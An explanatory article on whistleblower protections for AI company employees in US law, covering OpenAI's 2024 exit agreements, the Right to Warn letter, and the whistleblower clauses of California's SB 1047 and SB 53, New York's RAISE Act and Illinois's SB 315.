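# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees in US state and federal frontier AI bills

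## Why existing whistleblower law left gaps for AI employees

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports danger or wrongdoing inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss workers at any time and for almost any reason, so whistleblowers depend on statutes that forbid employers to punish them for reporting. Many states have a general whistleblower statute, and Congress has passed many narrower ones for particular industries, but nearly all of these laws were written before anyone sold large AI models.

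Since 2024, most US bills on frontier AI models, the most powerful ones, have included a whistleblower clause, which bars employers from silencing or punishing people who report specified dangers or violations. California's legislature put one in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and another in SB 53, which he signed a year later. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), a federal bill that deals only with whistleblower protection. These bills respond to a weakness in older law, which mostly protected employees who reported a breach of a statute or regulation and did little for those who reported a danger that no statute or regulation yet addressed.

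### The five parts of a whistleblower law

Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, a pay cut or other punishment for making a protected report. A statute against it defines a protected person (who may report), a protected subject (what the report may concern), a protected recipient (who may receive it), a forbidden act (what the employer may not do in response) and a remedy (what the employee can win if the employer retaliates).

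An employee who sues for retaliation must meet every requirement of the statute. For example, an engineer might tell a state agency that her employer falsified a legally required safety test, and lose her job a week later. She has a claim only if the statute counts her as an employee, covers falsified tests, and protects reports to that agency. Practically every such law forbids dismissal, and the remedy might be back pay, reinstatement or a penalty. If she had been an independent contractor, or had gone to a newspaper first, she could lose even if her report was entirely true. A mistaken report can still be protected. California requires only that the employee have "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, even if she turns out to be wrong.

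The same five parts organise the comparison of the AI bills in the sections that follow.

### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is California's general whistleblower law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state, so many AI employees would have to rely on it. According to FindLaw's text of the law, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee may disclose it to the police or another government body, to a manager above them, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law also protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry.

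The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, employees whose employer suspects them of having made a report, and employees whose relative made one. An employer who breaks these rules owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can award attorney's fees. According to the 2026 copy on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the section was last amended in 2023, so this wording was in force while legislators debated SB 1047 and SB 53.

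The first limit of California's Section 1102.5 is that it protects employees but not independent contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that frontier companies often give contractors the work most likely to turn up a danger, such as safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The section may cover agency staff, though, because its definition of "employer" includes businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor. The institute also thinks that a contractor who works full-time and long-term for one company could argue in court for employee status. Neither route helps an outside expert hired for three weeks to test a model before release.

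The limit on subject matter did more to shape the AI bills. Suppose that in mid-2024 a researcher had concluded that a model her company was about to sell could give expert help to someone building a biological weapon, and that her managers had decided to release it anyway. No California or federal statute required the company to test for that danger, or to hold the model back if a test found it. Section 1102.5 would have protected her only if she reasonably believed that the release violated some law. Its "reasonable cause" standard covers an employee who is reasonably mistaken about whether the company broke a law, but not one who knows that no law prohibited what it did.

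A good lawyer might have found a legal basis for protecting her. If the company had told customers or investors that the model was safe, those statements might have broken laws against deception, and a report framed in those terms might have qualified for protection. But she would have had to work out that theory before she spoke, and risk going unprotected if a court later rejected it. Her protection would also have depended on what the company had said, even though her evidence was about the model.

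However, section 1102.5 covers more reports whenever the legislature creates a new legal duty. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a breach of those duties. Part of the gap would therefore have closed when the duties took effect in January 2026, even if SB 53 had contained no whistleblower clause. Section 1102.5 would still not have covered reports of serious dangers that breached no legal duty.

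Trade secrets create another gap, because subdivision (g) exempts an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". AI companies treat much of what a safety report would have to contain as trade secrets, including unpublished test results and details of training. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reduces the problem by giving immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is therefore also unprotected by this immunity.

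### New York Labor Law section 740

New York's general statute is broader on both points. Section 740 of the Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate), defines "employee" to include former employees and independent contractors who "carry out work in furtherance of an employer's business enterprise" and are not themselves employers. It protects whistleblowing about any activity, policy or practice that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to involve a breach of law.

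That alternative came with the present wording of section 740, which took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. A 2003 appellate ruling, archived by Leagle, held that a claim under the older section "requires proof of an actual violation of law", and that the violation itself had to create the danger. Under that reading, New York employees had less protection than Californians, because a reasonable but mistaken belief was not enough.

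Before going to a public body, such as Congress, a state legislature, a court, a regulator or the police, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and must give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The statute waives this step in five situations, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, when the employee reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence, and when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. The employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order reinstatement, lost wages, legal costs, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. It can also make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if the suit had no basis in law or fact.

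If the researcher with the dangerous model had worked in New York, she would have had a plausible but uncertain claim in 2024. The word "specific" fits poorly with a risk that depends on what an unknown customer does with a model next year, and an employer would surely argue that a probability is not a danger. Still, the difference from California is large, which is relevant to New York legislators' later decision to leave a whistleblower clause out of their own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The New York text did not help most of the industry's staff anyway, because employment in San Francisco falls under California law.

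### The federal patchwork

Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. It has legislated industry by industry, often after a disaster or scandal. Workers in nuclear power, aviation, railways and food production each have their own statute, with its own list of subjects they are protected for reporting, but AI workers had no equivalent.

The best known of these laws for corporate staff is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, certain other frauds, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2024. The act did apply at publicly traded companies such as Alphabet and Meta, but a warning about a dangerous model would have counted only if the employee could tie it to fraud, for instance by showing that executives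 had misled shareholders about the danger.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a rule that mattered more for AI. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the commission about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies whether or not a company is publicly listed. In 2024 it gave OpenAI's employees a federal agency to complain to, though on a subject only distantly related to their concerns.

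### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Her article, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, described a lifetime ban on criticising the company, under which even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity (shares or similar units they had already earned), which Piper said was likely worth millions of dollars. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer interviewed by Vox called the threat "egregious and unusual".

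Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed within a day that the company's exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that "it should never have been something we had in any documents or communication". He added that the company had never used the provision and that he had not known of it. Vox then published leaked papers, including one dated 10 April 2023 bearing Altman's signature, which cast doubt on his claim that he had not known.

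OpenAI reversed itself on 23 May. In a memo that CNBC obtained and NBC Los Angeles carried, it told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees, not all.

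What Altman knew is still in dispute. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew about the agreements. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, notes that Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, which a Musk victory could damage. OpenAI did not respond directly to the allegation.

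The dispute over what Altman knew matters less legally than how the exit agreement worked. OpenAI could deter former employees from speaking, without dismissing anyone, by threatening to take away money they had already earned. The threat worked whether or not the company carried it out. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent employees from reporting legal violations to the government, but it does not protect public criticism of a lawful but risky decision, the kind of speech the exit agreement prohibited.

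### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The signatories wrote that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from doing so. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter on 4 June 2024, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

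It asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
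3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request was the most contentious because it called for companies to tolerate leaks of confidential material. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Even so, the third and fourth requests went well beyond existing law. Neither section 1102.5 nor section 740 treats the press or the public as a protected recipient. The letter was also addressed to companies, not legislators, so a company could later have withdrawn any promise it made in response.

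### The SEC complaint and Grassley's letter

In a letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler dated 1 July 2024, representatives of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the commission to act on a formal complaint about OpenAI's contracts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers' law firm listed the offending terms in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Press Release SEC AI Whistleblower Complaint* (2024). The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also had to keep agreements confidential even when the agreements themselves contained securities violations, and to waive the financial rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. According to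 Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, the firm argued that these terms potentially violated Rule 21F-17(a), among other laws.

The SEC complaint made clever use of the available law, but it also showed how little of that law concerned safety. If the SEC had agreed with every point, OpenAI's employees would have gained a clear right to talk to a financial regulator about securities violations, but no new protection for disclosing evidence that a model was dangerous.

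Grassley, whose office had obtained the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) cited the June open letter and Washington Post reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model, and said he was concerned that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". He asked OpenAI to answer three questions by 15 August: whether it had removed the restrictive terms, with copies of the new versions; how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities it had received from employees since 2023, and whether it had allowed them; and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that period. The second question addressed the consent clause, since a company with such a clause should have a record of employees' requests.

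OpenAI said it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process and that its whistleblower policy protected employees who raised issues with government agencies, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). A week later, two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent the company questions about its whistleblower protections to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). By then, the California legislature was in its last weeks of considering SB 1047, which had its own whistleblower clause.

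### The main bills

| Bill | Jurisdiction | Introduced | Status (latest known step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | January 2025 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | March 2025 | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| AIWPA (S. 1792) | US Congress | May 2025 | Introduced in the Senate |

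## From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. SB 1047, from 2024, was a broad safety bill with a whistleblower clause near the end. SB 53 followed in 2025 and for its first few months contained only a whistleblower clause and a plan for a public computing cluster.

### SB 1047 in the legislature

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to the version history of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it, five times in the Senate between March and May and five times in the Assembly between June and late August.

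The final version of SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to halt a model's training and operation, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued developers over violations. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the bill's thresholds, and a state consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

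The bill had a whistleblower clause before it reached this form. *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, an undated post by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm behind the SEC complaint against OpenAI, appears to describe an earlier draft, because it refers to "hazardous capabilities", a term missing from the final definitions. Under that draft, developers already could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did.

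The version of SB 1047 that the Legislature sent to Newsom protected employees who had "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules. "Even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", it also protected those who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and very costly damage. This second protection addressed the main weakness of section 1102.5, which did not cover dangers that broke no law.

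Developers would also have had to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors whose conduct was not in question. The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, with confidential or dangerous details removed, if doing so served the public interest. The anonymous channel would have met part of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for in June 2024. But the clause did not protect employees who went to the press, so officials would usually have decided whether the public learned of a complaint.

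In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes or promotes it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, told Newsom after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

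The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page from the nonprofit news organisation's legislative database, lists only 15 minutes of discussion on the Assembly floor and two on the Senate floor at this stage.

On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and argued that companies could reasonably test for such dangers and guard against them. The signatories disclosed nothing confidential, so the letter was lobbying rather than whistleblowing. They were a small share of the industry's workforce, but some were publicly disagreeing with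 their employers about whether the law was needed.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, he objected mainly that the bill chose its targets by size. He wrote that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He still agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

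Newsom did not object to SB 1047's whistleblower clause. It failed with the rest of the bill because a California governor can veto individual spending items but must otherwise sign or veto a bill as a whole. His silence is weak evidence that he approved of the clause, since a governor who rejects a bill's basic approach has little reason to comment on its employment provisions. His complaint that the bill focused on large models also applied less to this clause than to the rest of the bill. The clause would have protected only employees of the largest developers and their contractors, but they could have reported a dangerous model of any size.

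### SB 53 begins as a whistleblower bill

When Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, it contained only a statement that the legislature intended to create safeguards for frontier models, possibly using the findings of an expert group Newsom convened after the veto. On 27 February, Wiener replaced that statement with CalCompute and a whistleblower clause, both from SB 1047. The February text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), had no safety protocols, audits, incident reports or Board of Frontier Models, and none of SB 1047's liability or shutdown rules.

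SB 53 took parts of its whistleblower clause almost word for word from SB 1047. The clause's definition of "employee" still included contractors who dealt with "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives", although SB 53 defined none of those terms.

SB 53 moved the clause from the Business and Professions Code to the Labor Code. It protected reports to federal authorities and to colleagues with the power to investigate, as well as to the Attorney General, but no longer to the Labor Commissioner. Because SB 53 dropped the safety duties in SB 1047, employees could no longer report breaches of them. They could instead report a "critical risk", or false or misleading statements about how the developer managed that risk. The bill defined a critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage from listed causes.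 Wiener also added rules on proof and legal fees that favoured employees who sued. The version that the Legislature printed on 27 March revised the terms of the CalCompute consortium but did not change the whistleblower clause.

The bill's sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, includes their joint argument. The sponsors wrote that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know that a product was dangerous, but that broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could keep them from telling the government. They added that existing whistleblower law protected AI employees less because AI was "a nearly unregulated industry", in which dangerous conduct might be legal.

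The sponsors also presented the internal channel as a modest demand because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes. That helps explain why companies might accept the requirement, but a company can change or abandon a voluntary process at any time.

The Senate Judiciary Committee added that most government bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate large models without help from insiders. The committee had received no opposition by its deadline. Supporters then included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group. The Senate later passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. But trade associations criticised the whistleblower clause in September, so their absence in April does not show that they accepted it.

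### The governor's expert report

Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. The report dealt mostly with transparency, incident reporting, outside evaluation of models and which developers a law should cover.

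In a passage on whistleblowers that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the working group identified the same problem as the sponsors, that many existing whistleblower laws focus on violations of law. It gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which could clearly create a risk without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of" activities, perhaps borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

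The group endorsed the protections cautiously, without proposing statutory wording or saying which employees a law should protect. Wiener's whistleblower clause had already been in SB 53 since February and in SB 1047 before that, but the report gave him the support of a panel that Newsom himself had appointed.

### Transparency duties in July

The report had a larger effect on the rest of the bill. The 8 July version required developers of the largest models to publish a safety and security protocol describing how they tested for and reduced catastrophic risks. It also required them to publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers mainly had to disclose what they were doing and avoid materially false statements about it, and the bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be.

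These duties again gave employees something to report. The July clause protected disclosures about catastrophic risk (the new name for critical risk) and violations of the transparency rules. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms working on catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from contacting the authorities.

On 16 July, the Assembly privacy committee considered further amendments, which Wiener had accepted:

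- Developers would disclose the thresholds they used to decide whether a model had become dangerous.
- They would also disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, though the bill would not require them to have that ability.
- An incident that posed an imminent danger to life would have to go to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether each developer followed its own protocol.
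- The Attorney General would publish an annual, anonymised summary of incident and whistleblower reports.

The amendments also lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk and limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The committee passed the bill 10–0, after a 12–0 vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

### The September amendments

Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September, a week before the session ended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a second analysis, dated 11 September, that the changes responded to opposition. The table compares the main provisions outside the whistleblower clause.

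| Provision | After the July amendments | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summarised confidentially for the Office of Emergency Services |
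| Power to update the definition of covered developers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Local regulation of frontier models | No preemption | Preempted |

The September whistleblower clause dropped the contractors and outside firms covered in the July text and protected only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also protected reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, rather than reports of the risk itself.

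SB 53 also changed how the state would handle whistleblower reports. Under SB 1047, officials could have published a complaint in redacted form. SB 53 exempted employees' reports from the California Public Records Act and required only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The Attorney General could still pass individual reports to other parts of government.

### Supporters and opponents of SB 53

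By September, more than 50 organisations supported the bill, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Common Sense Media, the University of California and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not listed as supporters or opponents, although some of the trade associations that opposed the bill represent large technology companies.

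In its letter of support, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's main provisions. It said that it would have preferred federal legislation but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. It mainly argued that, without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. Anthropic also had an interest in the bill's passage because, by its own account, it already followed most of the practices that SB 53 would require. The law would therefore require relatively few changes from Anthropic while preventing competitors from doing less.

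The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Association opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, those three gave several reasons:

- A revenue threshold would exempt small companies that built dangerous models. The coalition had made a similar argument against SB 1047, and it now cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and the working group's own warning against such thresholds.
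- The bill did not account for other companies that modified a developer's model after its release.
- Quarterly risk summaries could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses if the state failed to protect them.
- A $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.
- The whistleblower clause created a special rule for one industry, although existing law already protected its employees.

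The last objection was partly wrong. The coalition claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report safety violations or dangers to public health, but that act covers reports of fraud and securities violations. The letter also cited Labor Code section 6310, which protects complaints about unsafe working conditions and so may not cover complaints about a model that endangers the public but not the employees who build it.

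The coalition had a better argument about clarity, calling the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective. A rule that covers only illegal conduct gives employers and employees a fairly definite test, whereas AI researchers often disagree about whether an experiment is risky at all. Wiener's standard had a precedent in New York's section 740, which has used nearly the same words since 2022 for employees in every industry. Neither text specifies how serious or likely a model's future misuse must be to count as a danger.

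The September amendments met several of the industry's earlier demands but kept the whistleblower clause. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

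## The clause in other states' bills

New York and Illinois have both enacted frontier AI laws modelled on California's, but only the Illinois law has a whistleblower clause. New York legislators copied a clause from SB 1047 into their bill in March 2025 but dropped it before the law took its final form in 2026. Illinois legislators copied theirs mostly word for word from SB 53, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026.

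### New York's first draft

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator, introduced a matching bill on 27 March. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included the same section 1422, "Protections, rights and obligations of employees", which barred large developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who reported "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm".

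Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 five months earlier, but Bores plainly worked from it. The table compares section 1422 with the final text of SB 1047, as reproduced in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text (2024) | RAISE Act, as introduced (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who count as employees | "unpaid advisors involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" | "unpaid advisors involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" |
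| Court orders | "may petition a court for appropriate temporary or preliminary injunctive relief" | "may petition a court for appropriate temporary or preliminary injunctive relief" |
| Dangers that break no law | "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law" | "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law" |

SB 53 is a less likely source than SB 1047. Wiener had added a whistleblower clause to SB 53 only six days before Bores introduced the RAISE Act. That clause protected reports of a "critical risk", whereas Bores used and defined SB 1047's term, "critical harm". Bores also copied parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 never had, such as a rule that courts "shall disregard corporate formalities" when a company has arranged its subsidiaries to escape liability.

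Bores copied SB 1047's clause into section 1422 but shortened it. He kept the protection for reports of danger and dropped the protection for reports that a developer had broken the bill's safety rules. An employee who reported that a developer had skipped a required audit would have had to connect the missing audit to a risk of critical harm or rely on section 740, New York's general whistleblower law. Bores also left out the anonymous internal channel and officials' power to publish complaints.

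He also widened the clause to protect employees who only threatened to disclose information, as section 740 does. A separate section, 1423, set the penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the employee, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. SB 1047 had relied on a similar penalty in California's section 1102.5. In May 2025, Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* welcomed the section and noted that it never used the word "whistleblower".

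The next version of the bill, S6953-A, kept the clause. According to the New York State Senate's published text, developers would now send their safety protocols and incident reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, while employees would still report to the Attorney General. Gounardes also strengthened the duty to tell employees about their rights. Developers would have to put up a notice, inform existing staff within 90 days of the law taking effect, and inform new staff when they started work.

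### How New York lost the clause

The Legislature passed a later version, S6953-B, in June 2025, probably without the clause. In December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) listed what the bill was losing in negotiations with Hochul, including a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm. Employee protections were not on the list, although the article named whistleblower protection as a feature of California's law. This evidence is indirect. The list came from one person familiar with the talks and included the duty to report safety incidents, which the final law kept.

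Hochul wanted to replace most of the RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of the publication's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto", because the largest developers already had to meet the same requirements in California. The main gain would be that New York's Attorney General could also punish violations. Other sources said Hochul's changes went further than the local industry group Tech:NYC had asked for.

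Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Legislators had agreed to amend it in the next session, a common arrangement in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amending bill, S8828, delayed enforcement until January 2027. S8828 also replaced the entire original text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new requirements for safety frameworks as "copied from the TFAIA", an abbreviation of SB 53's formal title, and notes that the amendments removed the annual independent audit.

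The 2026 amendments did not restore the whistleblower clause. The New York State Senate's published text of the Assembly version, A9449, has ten sections, none of which protects employees. The bill includes SB 53's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" but not its definition of "covered employee", which is needed only for a whistleblower clause.

The governor wanted New York to have California's law, but New York's version lacks the whistleblower clause, one of the best-known parts of that law. The most likely reason is that section 740 already covered much the same reports, so legislators may have thought a second clause unnecessary.

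A more mundane explanation is also possible. SB 53's transparency rules are in California's Business and Professions Code, but its whistleblower clause is in the Labor Code, so anyone who copied the rules into New York's General Business Law would have had to copy the clause separately. The amending bill's findings suggest that legislators were thinking mainly about what companies would tell the state. They call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures by frontier developers" and for prompt incident reports, two kinds of information that a company controls.

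The omission leaves New York employees with less protection than the first draft offered, but they still have some. Because the RAISE Act creates new legal duties, section 740 now covers reports that a developer has broken them. The state must also set up a way for "a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, and an employee could use it. But section 740's rule about telling a supervisor first would usually apply, whereas section 1422 would have let employees go straight to the Attorney General. Section 1422 would also have forbidden developers from preventing disclosures, while section 740 is aimed at retaliation and has no such express ban.

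### Illinois copies SB 53

Illinois's law is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Mary Edly-Allen sponsored it in the Senate and Daniel Didech in the House. Both are Democrats, but the legislative tracking service LegiScan classes the bill's sponsorship as "Broadly Bipartisan" in *IL SB0315*.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, a Senate floor amendment replaced the bill's entire original text. The Senate passed the amended bill on 21 May 2026, and the General Assembly finished approving it on 29 May. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that Pritzker signed it on 6 July. He said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

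The whistleblower clause is section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. At least three of its phrases match the wording of SB 53 that the Institute for Law & AI quotes:

- Employees may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it stems from a catastrophic risk.
- They may report it to a colleague with "authority to investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue".
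- Large developers must provide "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information".

The first phrase is good evidence of copying because Illinois already had a similar one. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger", with the adjectives in the opposite order. Legislators adapting their own law would probably have kept its word order. Section 20 of SB 315 instead uses California's order, while section 90, which amends the Whistleblower Act, uses Illinois's.

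Some of the wording is older than SB 53. Section 20 requires the company to send anyone who reports through the internal channel "a monthly update" on the status of its investigation. SB 1047 had the same requirement in almost the same words. It also gave developers the same choice between displaying a permanent notice of employees' rights and sending a written one every year. Parts of the clause that Newsom vetoed in 2024 are therefore now law in both Illinois and California.

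The phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk" widened the clause in 2024 but narrowed it in the two laws eventually enacted. SB 1047 and the first RAISE draft counted contractors and unpaid advisors as employees if they did that work. In SB 53, Wiener used the same words to define a "covered employee", which limited protection to those of a company's own staff who did that work. Illinois used the phrase the same way.

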